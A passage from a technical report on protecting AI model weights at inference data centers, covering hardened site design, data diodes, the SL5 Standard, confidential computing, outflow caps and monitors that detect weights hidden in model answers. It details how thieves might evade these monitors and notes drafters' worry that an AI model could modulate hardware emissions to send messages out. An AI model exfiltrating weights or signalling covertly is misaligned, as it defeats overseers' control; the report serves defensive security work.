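Concentrating the models in three sites could raise the risk at each one, because spies would have fewer targets to study. But three sites would carry more total risk than 20 sites at 2% each only if the risk at each of the three rose above 12.6%, about six times as high. This break-even point does not depend on q, because the shared risk applies equally to both fleets.

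Extra attention from attackers could plausibly cause a large increase, even a sixfold one, in the risk of theft through staff at each site. If three large sites need as many technicians in total as 20 small ones did, an intelligence service has just as many people to approach. Such an increase is less likely for most other routes. Every site already held a complete copy of the weights, so each is no more valuable to a thief than before, and a state that badly wanted the weights could already have focused on one building. The company can also put its whole security budget into the three sites. If it instead moves the same equipment into fewer halls and pockets the savings, the skeptic may well be right.

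### Different chips and different clouds

Much of the unevenness between sites comes from how developers get computing capacity. They rent it from several cloud companies and run their models on several kinds of accelerator, so a single model can depend on a mix of buildings, operators and hardware.

No common standard ensures consistent security across sites. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It found that operators must either treat these sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls, with no consistent way to show that the controls work. It covers training sites with a single owner and warns that other chips, other ownership arrangements and inference make the problem far more complicated.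 Serving a model through several clouds involves all three.

Responsibility for security is also split among several companies. The chip designer writes the firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), another company assembles the server, the cloud company runs the building, and the developer supplies the model. IAPS says weaknesses that span several vendors are among the most urgent to fix. It also thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who measure a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Proprietary designs make this hard for independent researchers to check.

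Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart or reprogram the machine remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of this management layer can spread across a whole cluster. Whether it also spreads to other sites depends on how the company designs its management network. If each site has its own network, the weakness counts toward p. A single control center for the whole fleet is cheaper to staff but makes the same weakness a shared cause.

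Using several kinds of accelerator raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one site to fail. It does help keep a service running, since a flaw in one kind is less likely to stop every site. If, for illustration, each kind had an independent 5% chance per year of a flaw that lets someone take the weights, the risk from this source would be 5% for a fleet with one kind, about 10% with two and about 14% with three. These figures don't depend on the number of sites, so three sites on three clouds with three kinds of chip could be more exposed to such flaws than ten sites built to one design.

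Because AI hardware has few suppliers, buyers have little leverage to demand better security from them, and a developer that standardizes on one chip gives up some of that leverage. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many new data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. A developer short of capacity will be tempted to take whatever chips and buildings it can get, and its fleet will then grow fastest where p is highest.

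## How a hardened inference site works

Serving a model from three sites instead of 20 helps most when the three are far harder to break into than ordinary data centers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for such a site, called a secure inference data center (SIDC). An SIDC only runs trained models, so it doesn't need the training data, experimental code and research staff that make a training site hard to close off.

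RAND says that SIDCs could be built today with proven technologies, though in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The new claim covers much less than a normal commercial service, because an SIDC has limited connectivity, fixed software, and few people with physical access to the machines. No working site has tested the claim yet, so it rests on how well the parts have worked elsewhere. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

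### A question goes in and an answer comes out

The design combines strict partitioning, one-way data diodes and formally verified exchanges between zones. Suppose a government analyst asks a model in an SIDC to explain a malicious program from a power company's computers. The site in this example has an outer zone, which deals with users, and an inner zone, which holds the weights. A real site would probably have more zones.

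The analyst's question arrives in the outer zone, which checks her account and communicates with her agency. Partitioning means this zone shares no machines or ordinary network with the inner one. An attacker who took over every computer in the outer zone could read the agency's questions and answers and send their own questions, but would find no weights there.

The question then crosses a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common type, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can emit light, so no software can send anything back through the fiber, even if an attacker fully controls the machines. A firewall also restricts traffic, but it relies on software, which can have bugs.

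Diodes complicate communication. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver normally confirms each batch and the sender resends whatever got lost. A diode blocks these confirmations, so the outer zone can't learn whether a question arrived. It has to send each question several times or add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

On the far side, a small program or circuit checks that the question has exactly the expected form, for example plain text below a fixed length with a valid request number. RAND would use formal methods here, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tried in a test. The designers might prove that only well-formed questions enter the inner zone, and that each question produces at most one answer of limited length.

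Such a proof covers only what the designers thought to state. If they left out timing, a program could satisfy the proof and still leak secrets through the delays between its answers. Proofs also become much harder as programs grow, which fits RAND's emphasis on minimal, purpose-built features. RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit" because the same engineering effort covers everything from the site's purpose down to its electronics.

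A replica in the inner zone then computes the answer. After another check, the answer leaves through a second diode that points outward, and the outer zone passes it to the analyst.

Two diodes in opposite directions form a loop, so the site is not one-way. An attacker can still ask a question and read the reply, as any user can, but nobody outside can open an ordinary two-way connection to a machine near the weights. An attacker who finds a flaw in the equipment that sends answers cannot send it instructions from outside, because its diode carries data only outward. Everything that enters has to pass the check on questions. The diodes do not stop a compromised program inside from hiding pieces of the weights in the answers, so the site also needs an outflow limit.

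Running the model on the user's terminal avoids the loop altogether, but it puts a copy of the weights on every terminal, which defeats the purpose of protecting them. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal of this kind, which receives data over a one-way broadcast or diode and has no path back to any outside network. Srinivasan and Vasu have filed a provisional patent application on parts of the design. It protects the user's questions well, because they never leave the terminal.

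### Chips that can do less

Ordinary accelerators are general-purpose machines, with commands that can copy any block of memory to another place. These commands help programmers but could also help a thief. Purpose-built hardware could leave them out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes an accelerator that performs only the operations needed to run a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

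The proposed chip would also block some less obvious attacks. Components inside a chip share a data path called a bus, and one component can signal to another by making it wait. The chip would give each component fixed time slots on the bus, so its activity could not change how long the others wait. It would also attach a cryptographic tag to memory addresses and reject forged ones. Attackers commonly turn harmless code into an attack by making a program jump to a step outside its approved sequence, and the chip would block such jumps.

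Such a chip is harder to protect from an attacker who has it on a workbench. The US government's FIPS 140-3 standard covers tamper resistance for cryptographic devices, but it was not explicitly designed to withstand attacks by states. *AI Security Priorities* calls for a stricter specification, with sensors that detect intrusion, automatic erasure of secrets, hardened enclosures and defenses against attacks that measure a chip's power use. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop.

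That estimate seems to conflict with RAND's view that proven technologies are enough. Both could be right if an SIDC relies on walls, guards and limiting access to a few people where its chips' own protections fall short. In that case the chips would be safe only inside the building, and the operator would have to destroy or closely guard every one it removed.

### Five choices and what they rule out

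*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Comer and Young, explains the reasoning behind this kind of site more openly. It aims to protect an AI data center against losses caused by a state attacker. Comer works at RAND, and several of the presentation's choices match the SIDC's restrictions.

Comer and Young used STPA, a safety engineering method that begins with the losses to prevent and works back to the rules that each part of a system must follow. They started with the steps in a generic data center and aggressively cut steps and features it could do without. They then defined how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process. The table lists the five resulting choices. The last column is an inference from those choices, since they were not designing a public service.

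| Topic | Comer and Young's choice | What a public chat or agent service would lose |
|---|---|---|
| System availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent | Replies within seconds at any hour |
| Software and connectivity | Fixed software, no networking | Web search, live links to customers' files, frequent updates |
| Design approach | Custom, special-purpose | Standard cloud hardware that can switch to other work |
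| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Quick replacement of failed parts, fast expansion |
| Human presence | Minimal staff on site | Prompt repairs by hand |

Intermittent service would hurt agents more than chat. An agent is a model that works through a long task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading the results before it decides on the next step. If the site took five minutes to return each answer, a person who asked one question would wait five minutes, but an agent that needed 200 steps would wait 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

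A site with fixed inner software could still support some agents. The model only has to produce text that names a tool, and a computer outside the site could run the tool and send back the result, so the tools could change without changes to the inner software. Similarly, a developer could keep its safety classifiers in the outer zone and update them when users find a new way around them. But every tool call crosses the boundary again, and the results come from the open internet, where an attacker can plant text that manipulates the model.

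"No networking" is stricter than the SIDC report. Read literally, it means a question can get in only by courier on physical media or over a direct line to a known user. RAND lists "limited connectivity", which would allow a link through data diodes.

The limits on parts and staff are a problem because hardware in the newest facilities fails so often. An operator could install spares in advance and leave broken machines in place until the next scheduled visit. If the illustrative site with 770 replicas lost one replica a day and admitted technicians once a month, about 30 replicas, or 4% of the site, would be idle by the end of the month, which is tolerable. At five failures a day, a fifth of the site would be idle by then, and the operator would have to choose between more visits and more spare machines.

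Comer and Young concluded that the usual approach, adding security controls to a general-purpose data center, has limited potential. They present this as a lesson from the exercise and give no measurements to support it, but it explains why they removed features instead of guarding them. They also found that it was possible to balance conflicting demands for security and usability. They described the data center as a "factory". A factory makes a known product, so its managers can check whether each door and pipe is needed to make it. Commercial cloud operators have trouble doing this because they do not know what customers will want next month.

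RAND accepts that these constraints limit where an SIDC makes sense, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security users already work with closed networks and scheduled access. Emergency response fits intermittent service less well, and would probably need a site that operators keep ready for a few known agencies. RAND's recommendation does not cover the Milan engineer and millions of customers like her. To serve them from a hardened site, a developer would have to relax some of the five choices and accept more risk.

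### Rooms and people in the SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant for a company that trains, studies and uses its models internally, so it allows more activity near the weights than an SIDC does. To compensate, it sets detailed rules for the rooms, staff and code in each Weight Enclave.

The rooms follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for spaces where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. Each entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Sensors cover the entry points and the space inside. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if secret material lies open in the room, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers,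 so even a remote site with few technicians would need guards close by.

The rooms need radio shielding and filtered power to protect against spies who read a computer's radio emissions or power use. Staff must also remove or disable every wireless device, camera and microphone. Racks that process the protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a 10-billion-fold cut in power. The drafters also worry that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

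These rules were written for secure offices and meeting rooms, and a data center is harder to seal. A 100-megawatt hall needs a lot of cooling and many thick power cables, and every pipe, duct and cable must pass through the barrier without leaving a gap. The drafters think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers. They have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. They also let a company's own security chief certify the site, and ask whether that gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

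The Standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A technician from a chip company needs a constant escort, and someone must log everything the technician does. Important operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

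A rule of two makes it much harder for an insider to act alone, but it does not stop two who work together. The US government's control catalog, which the Standard extends, suggests rotating the people who do this duty to reduce that risk. Better vetting would help too. Under the Standard, every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government security clearances, and the company interviews both the candidates for the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

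The drafters call this the strongest feasible private version of a clearance program but doubt it is strong enough. Private investigators can use only sources lawfully open to them, and state laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. An intelligence service that plants a job candidate prepares for these checks. The drafters ask whether companies will need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws.

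### Which code can touch the weights

An enclave runs only code that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The accelerators themselves check the signatures, down to the individual operations that make up a workload. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, as researchers do elsewhere. Experimental programs, including ones that AI models write, run in confined machines outside the enclave.

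Signing each operation does not by itself prevent a composition attack, in which an intruder combines approved operations to do harm. One approved operation might copy a block of memory into a work area, and another might send the work area's contents out as the model's answer. Each is necessary and harmless on its own, but an intruder who can choose the order could copy weights into the work area and send them out.

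The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mentions two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip's firmware verifies that operations run in an approved sequence. The other remedy is to merge the whole computation into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. Fused kernels need no help from the chip company but may be more complicated to build. Either remedy should be easier at an inference-only site, which repeats the same computation for every request, than at a research site. The standard lists the feasibility of both for normal workloads as an open question.

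### Encryption down to the chip

A company can encrypt a model's weights while storing or sending them, but a processor needs them decrypted to run the model. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, according to a paper on confidential inference from Anthropic. The weights are therefore readable somewhere whenever the model answers a question. Confidential computing is designed to make that place as small as possible.

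A hardened inference site reserves a part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot look into. The hardware decrypts the data only there. Before anyone sends secrets to this environment, the machine has to prove what it is and what software it is running, through a process called attestation.

One recent system shows the steps. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers that place weights on other organizations' machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the exchange runs as follows:

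1. The protected program asks a separate server, the key broker, for a challenge, a random value that nobody can use twice.
2. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for encrypting the reply. The accelerator can be required to sign as well.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them, and whether the statement is fresh.
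4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key for the weights so that only this program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The accelerator can sign attestations because it contains a private key the manufacturer fused into the silicon. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes this for the company's Blackwell chips and adds that attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, inference kept up to 98% of its normal performance. The protection covers up to eight linked accelerators on the HGX B200 and B300 servers, so a model that needs more than eight would also need protection for the connections between groups.

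Large companies already use similar methods, mostly to protect users' data rather than model weights. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*, a forum post, lists services from Apple, Meta and Google that process users' data without letting the operator read it. In those services, the operator also owns the model. A hardened inference site has to protect the model's owner instead, and the people it must keep away from the weights may include the owner of the building.

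The largest gap is physical attacks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that commercial threat models for confidential computing, which list the attacks a product is supposed to withstand, exclude physical attacks. Vendors who use these models therefore don't promise protection against someone probing the chips. Researchers have documented such attacks. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can make another computer sign statements as if it were genuine. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorized or stolen. The revocation check in step 3 helps only after somebody notices the theft.

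The Standard names a second gap in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted environment in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the accelerator. The drafters want the accelerator to control its own memory and block the host's access even if an attacker fully controls the host. Newer hardware may narrow this gap. CoreWeave, a cloud company, expects to offer Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the fourth quarter of 2026. It plans to extend the third generation of NVIDIA's protections across Rubin's processors, accelerators and the links between them. That plan widens coverage but doesn't specify that the accelerator would control its own memory in the way the drafters want.

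Support for confidential computing also differs between chip brands. Google's own accelerators did not yet offer it, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post elsiejang1 wrote after November 2025. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, so at the time it could not have applied one confidential-computing rule to all of them.

Confidential computing and a hardened building protect against different attacks. The chip's protection works against malicious administrators and compromised servers, which walls do not stop. The building keeps out people with probes, whom the chip's designers did not plan for. A developer that relies on confidential computing in 20 rented halls has only the halls' ordinary security against a physical attack. Because every site trusts the same signatures, a flaw in the attestation system could also expose all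 of them to theft.

### What an existing site could add

Whether a developer can convert some of its current data centers or must build new ones depends on the security measure. Conversion looks realistic for protection against criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack, and estimates that a company could add them step by step within six to 12 months.

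SL5 leaves much less room for a late start, because the measures in the Standard take years to prepare. The Standard does not sort them by how hard each would be to add to a working site, so the middle column below is this report's judgment.

| Measure | Adding it to an existing site | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people, logs, signed software | Feasible | Staff lose the freedom to log in and fix things |
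| Vetted custodians and escorts | Feasible but slow | Screening takes time, and private vetting has limits |
| Fused kernels | Possibly feasible | Engineers must rebuild and verify the model's software |
| Shielded racks | Hard | Cooling, cabling and space in the existing hall |
| Rooms built to ICD 705 | Very hard in a working hall | Every wall, pipe and cable becomes part of the barrier |
| Security features in accelerators | Only by replacing the chips | Designers must include them before manufacturing |

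The row on accelerators is the least obvious. Chip companies fix a design years before customers can buy the chip, and the drafters warn that a customer cannot influence the design afterward. But data centers replace their accelerators far more often than their buildings. A site from 2024 could get much better chips in its next upgrade, if the developer asked for the right features early enough, but it would still have its old building. A company short of time might therefore do best to build a new shell now and fill it with ordinary chips until better ones arrive.

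Researchers are also studying retrofits that block hidden channels. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, deals with countries that want to verify an agreement on how others use their AI chips. Inspectors could attach network taps that intercept traffic to and from the accelerators, but the taps work only if nearly all communication passes through them. Signals through other channels, such as changes in power use, would escape. In this setting the inspectors distrust the site's owner, but a developer that wants to seal its own data halls faces many of the same leaks.

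The general advice is to build early, and IAPS judges that including security features from the outset is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centers nor the AI companies secure enough to stop state attackers from stealing weights. A developer that waits until a model clearly needs SL5 protection will probably have nowhere suitable to put it.

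### How far the NIST draft goes

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, the July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is the American government's main technical guidance on AI data centers. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a companion effort. It therefore omits most of the physical features that distinguish a hardened site.

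Within its scope, the draft makes the basic recommendations that operators log questions and answers, check every user and device continuously, use confidential computing, and require a person to approve critical actions such as deploying a new model. It endorses designing security in from the beginning. It also mentions limiting the rate of traffic in and out as an option for some high-security data centers.

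The draft's approach is closer to the general-purpose kind that Comer and Young found disappointing. The gateway in its access zone does much more than pass on requests, and the storage zone may fetch data from outside while the model is answering. Guo and Tomlinson recognize that these functions expose the access zone to greater threats, and they respond with more monitoring. An SIDC would drop most of these functions, but the draft more realistically describes what a company with paying customers runs today.

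European guidance reads more like a list of requirements but has similar limits. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports on a specification from the European standards body ETSI that prohibits remote access to accounts with full control of a machine and includes decryption tied to particular hardware. The specification applies to AI computing platforms in general, including small installations outside data centers, so it is not a design for resisting attacks by a state.

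The NIST draft, whose public comment period ended on 25 September 2026, is voluntary for private companies but could become binding in practice. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that federal contractors already have to follow earlier NIST publications and that the final version may enter procurement rules too. Until NIST finishes the companion work, a developer that wants rules for physical and personnel security has to borrow them from the intelligence agencies, as the SL5 Task Force did.

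## Limiting how much data can leave the site

Even with data diodes, a hardened site has to let answers out, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them. An outflow limit, the physical cap on outgoing data, slows this theft because a model is so much larger than its answers. The example model from the first section takes up 1 TB, or a million megabytes (MB), while a page of text takes up a few thousandths of a megabyte. If the outgoing line can carry only slightly more data than the answers need, even a thief who controls every computer inside has to wait for the whole copy to pass through it.

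The waiting time is a simple division:

time = weight size ÷ permitted outflow

This assumes that the thief uses the whole line, which somebody would notice because it leaves no room for customers' answers. A careful thief would use a small part of the line and take longer.

### One group of chips and a whole site

The speeds in this example are illustrative. Suppose the group of chips that holds one replica produces 50,000 tokens a second for all its users together. At 2 bytes per token, a figure that Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, call reasonable, the answers need

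50,000 × 2 bytes = 0.1 MB per second.

If each group's outbound traffic is capped at exactly the 100 KB per second it needs, copying 1 TB takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. A site with 200 such groups produces 10 million tokens a second and needs 20 MB per second, so a single cap around the whole site would let 1 TB out in about 14 hours.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) groups leaks by how long they take. A very fast leak ends before people can react. One that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to find and stop it, and one that takes many months may deliver a model that is no longer worth stealing. The cap around one group puts the theft in the slowest category, and the cap around the site puts it in the fastest.

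Serving a model from fewer sites weakens a site-wide cap on outgoing data, because each site needs a higher cap. If a fleet produces 30 million tokens a second from 30 equal sites, each site needs 2 MB per second, and a thief in one of them needs almost six days to steal the model. With three sites, each needs 20 MB per second, and the theft takes 14 hours. A company that concentrates its traffic has to cap each group of chips, or each of many small enclaves inside the building.

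Smaller limits help only if a thief who gets into one group can't easily get into the rest. A thief in all 200 groups could take a different two-hundredth of the weights from each and still finish in 14 hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe the same attack with 10,000 servers. If every group runs the same flawed software, the thief could use that flaw to get into all of them. The groups also need separate management accounts and no network path between them.

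The result also depends on chip speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip machine might need about 1.4 MB per second to serve DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model. That is 14 times the outflow of the group in the example, and at that rate 1 TB would leave in eight days. Faster chips loosen the limit unless models grow as quickly.

### Control SC-7(10)

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* limits outgoing data under control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". In the US government's control catalog, this control already calls for organizations to prevent data theft and test whether their defenses work. The SL5 standard adds that hardware must enforce each Weight Enclave's limit. Companies must still count outgoing data, look for unusual traffic and search for hidden messages, but the hardware limit is meant to keep the weights inside even if all of these measures fail to detect a theft.

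The control depends on the stated assumption that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where this is false, the company needs other controls. The assumption is less secure for a busy public service. The illustrative site sends out as much data as its own model contains every 14 hours, while one group takes 116 days to send that much. The drafters want limits that make theft infeasible within "acceptable time scales", but they don't give a number of days and list the bandwidth thresholds among their open questions.

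At least one developer, Anthropic, has started to use such limits. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outgoing traffic) among more than 100 security measures. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limit over time until a thief would very probably be caught before finishing. It also said setting limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which helped its security team in other ways.

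### The proposal behind the limit

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) makes the fullest public argument for the idea, though Greenblatt does not claim to have invented it. The post estimates how much text a developer's best model will send out over its lifetime. If serving a model took far more computing power than training it, the developer would probably do better to train a stronger model. Greenblatt therefore concludes that the total output is unlikely to exceed the size of the weights by more than a few orders of magnitude, and might be about the same size. The estimate is weaker for smaller, cheap models sold in huge volumes.

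Greenblatt then proposes compressing the answers. An inner data center runs the strong model, and an outer one runs a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The weaker model is trained to imitate the strong one. When the strong model writes an answer, the inner site sends only the information that the weaker model needs to reconstruct it. This method, called arithmetic coding, uses almost no data for a word that the weaker model would have predicted and more for a surprising one. The questions don't have to be sent back out, since the outer site already has them.

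In a small experiment by Fabien Roger that accompanies the post, this took less than 1 bit per token, against 16 bits in the running example. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits, but the experiment suggested that reaching that figure would need further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. The experiment used small models that gave the same answer every time, so it is weak evidence about a commercial service with varied answers.

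In Greenblatt's example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up a tenth as much space as the weights. At 2 bytes per token, they would take up 16 times as much space as the weights. Whether the assumption behind SC-7(10) holds for a popular model may therefore depend on how well its answers compress.

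Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without breaching the building's physical security, and at about 60% that they would be a useful defense without such a guarantee. These are guesses, and Greenblatt says in the post that he isn't a security expert. Only the companies know the key figure, the ratio of output to weights.

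### What else moves the figure

A thief can also shrink the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and after repair it lost only 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The same amount of training starting from random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the repaired model's performance depended on the stolen weights.

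The example model already uses 8 bits per parameter, so the same treatment would make it about seven times smaller, roughly 144 gigabytes. A thief in one group would then need 17 days instead of 116. Brown and colleagues think that larger models may compress even further, perhaps to 0.1 bits per parameter for a model with 70 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker, because they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test the repaired model.

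A shorter theft also gives defenders fewer days to notice. If they had a 2% chance of catching the thief each day (an illustrative rate), a 116-day theft would finish undetected about 10% of the time, and a 17-day theft about 71% of the time.

Developers can reduce the outflow by keeping reasoning text inside the site. Many models generate long reasoning before they answer, and customers often don't need to see it. The SL5 Standard suggests removing these "thinking tokens" before the answer crosses the boundary. If they made up 80% of all tokens, the required outflow would fall to a fifth. The site would have to store the reasoning for later turns of the conversation, and any safety monitoring that uses it would also have to run inside.

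The table combines these changes, with the cap always set at exactly what the answers need.

| Illustrative case | Thief in one group | Thief using a site-wide cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights, 2 bytes per token | 116 days | 14 hours |
| Weights compressed to 144 gigabytes | 17 days | 2 hours |
| Reasoning text (80% of tokens) kept inside | 579 days | 3 days |
| Answers coded at 1 bit per token | 5 years | 9 days |
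| Answers coded and weights compressed | 266 days | 32 hours |

Images need much more bandwidth than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between machines on a small test cluster. Text summaries at one request every two seconds stayed far below 1 MB per second, but images at the same rate reached bursts of about 0.7 MB per second. Short videos needed less bandwidth than images because the chips took so long to generate each one. A line that could carry 0.7 MB per second continuously would let 1 TB out in under 17 days, while serving only a handful of chips. Images can also hide more data than text, since small changes to the pixels are invisible. Where image and video generators are separate models, a developer could run them outside the enclave.

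Logs can unintentionally use up the limit. A log of every question and answer is larger than the answers alone, often by a lot, because customers paste in long documents. The outer zone already handles both, so it can keep that log, and only short status reports need to come from inside. This would be less convenient for engineers, who would have to study any crash report that includes a copy of a chip's memory on site, because it might contain part of the weights.

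Software updates and new weights don't count against the outflow limit because they travel inward, but they affect where engineers can place it. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, ordinary inference stayed within a limit of 1 MB per second, but loading a model onto the chips exceeded it. A group limited to 0.1 MB per second in both directions would need 116 days to load its model. The limit should therefore apply only to data leaving the group. The storage that supplies weights to all the groups must have a fast link to them but no route to the outgoing line.

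### Checking that the text came from the model

The cap leaves room for every byte of the answers, so a thief who can use them all to carry stolen data could finish in the times shown in the table. Recent research tries to reduce the share a thief can use without being caught.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers. If those numbers come from a recorded starting value, called a seed, a second server with the same weights and seed should pick the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate, well-protected verification server that reruns a random sample of past answers this way. A message hidden in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and the changes show up as mismatches. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the verification server already has the full text and can examine every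 position in one pass.

Even honest servers don't match perfectly, because chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. In about 2% of positions, this leaves the next token undetermined, and a thief can hide data there. The method therefore scores how plausible it is that each token results from rounding differences and flags the implausible ones.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a thief avoiding flags could use less than 0.5% of the normal capacity, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. At the illustrative site, the same slowdown would extend the theft from 14 hours to about 116 days, as long as it would take if each group were limited separately. The paper gives the share of honest tokens falsely flagged as 1%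 in one place and 0.01% in another. At 10 million tokens a second, even the lower rate would produce 1,000 false flags every second if the server checked everything.

The server doesn't have to check every message for hidden data. If 1% of messages carry it, 460 randomly chosen messages have a 99% chance of including at least one. This works only if the thief cannot predict which messages the server will choose, influence the seeds, or alter the logs. It also assumes that the thief has no other way to send signals, such as varying the delay between answers. The method only detects theft, so someone still has to cut the connection.

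In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested running the alarms continuously. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues triggered the alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method classed as dangerous. Within 250 responses, this rule gave a false alarm on nearly all legitimate traffic, and it missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

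The replacement keeps a running score that rises with each response containing a suspicious mismatch and falls with each response that has none. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The thresholds are set to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the traffic and software stay similar to those used to calibrate it. Across four models with up to 32 billion parameters, the monitor caught every thief who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms.

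A thief who knows the seed can restrict the changes to positions where honest servers also disagree. In tests of this attack, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model after a median of 85 responses, but did not detect a leak of 0.030 bits per token from another within the 250 responses tested. At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who controlled the whole illustrative site would need about 300 days to copy 1 TB, or 44 days if the weights were compressed first.

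An outflow limit does not protect small secrets. At the same undetected rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief could copy an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then need only the key. The developer therefore also has to protect its encrypted backups, or keep their keys in hardware that never releases them.

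## The delay that users would notice

Serving a model from a few sites would put most users farther from the weights, so their questions and answers would spend longer in transit. Whether they noticed would depend on the rest of the wait. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh built a system that chooses where to send each request, and Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, split the time to first token, the delay before the first piece of the answer appears, into three parts:

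time to first token = network travel + queueing + reading the prompt

The model then needs time to write the rest of the answer. Moving it to another continent increases travel time and may lengthen or shorten the queue, but the chips process the prompt and generate the answer as fast as before.

### How long the trip takes

Light in glass fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so a round trip takes about 1 ms per 100 km of distance. Sydney is roughly 15,700 km from northern Virginia, so the round trip takes at least 157 ms. Actual round trips take longer because cables don't follow the shortest path and the equipment along them adds delay. *Ashburn, USA → Sydney, Australia RTT*, a page that tracks delays on one operator's network, gives an average of 188 ms between Virginia and Sydney on 20 October 2026, with individual round trips between 180 and 210 ms.

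The table shows Microsoft's published median round-trip times between its own data centers for the 30 days to 29 June 2025. A user's home or office connection would add a little more delay.

| From | To Virginia | To the US West Coast (faster of California and Washington State) |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 93 ms | 159 ms |
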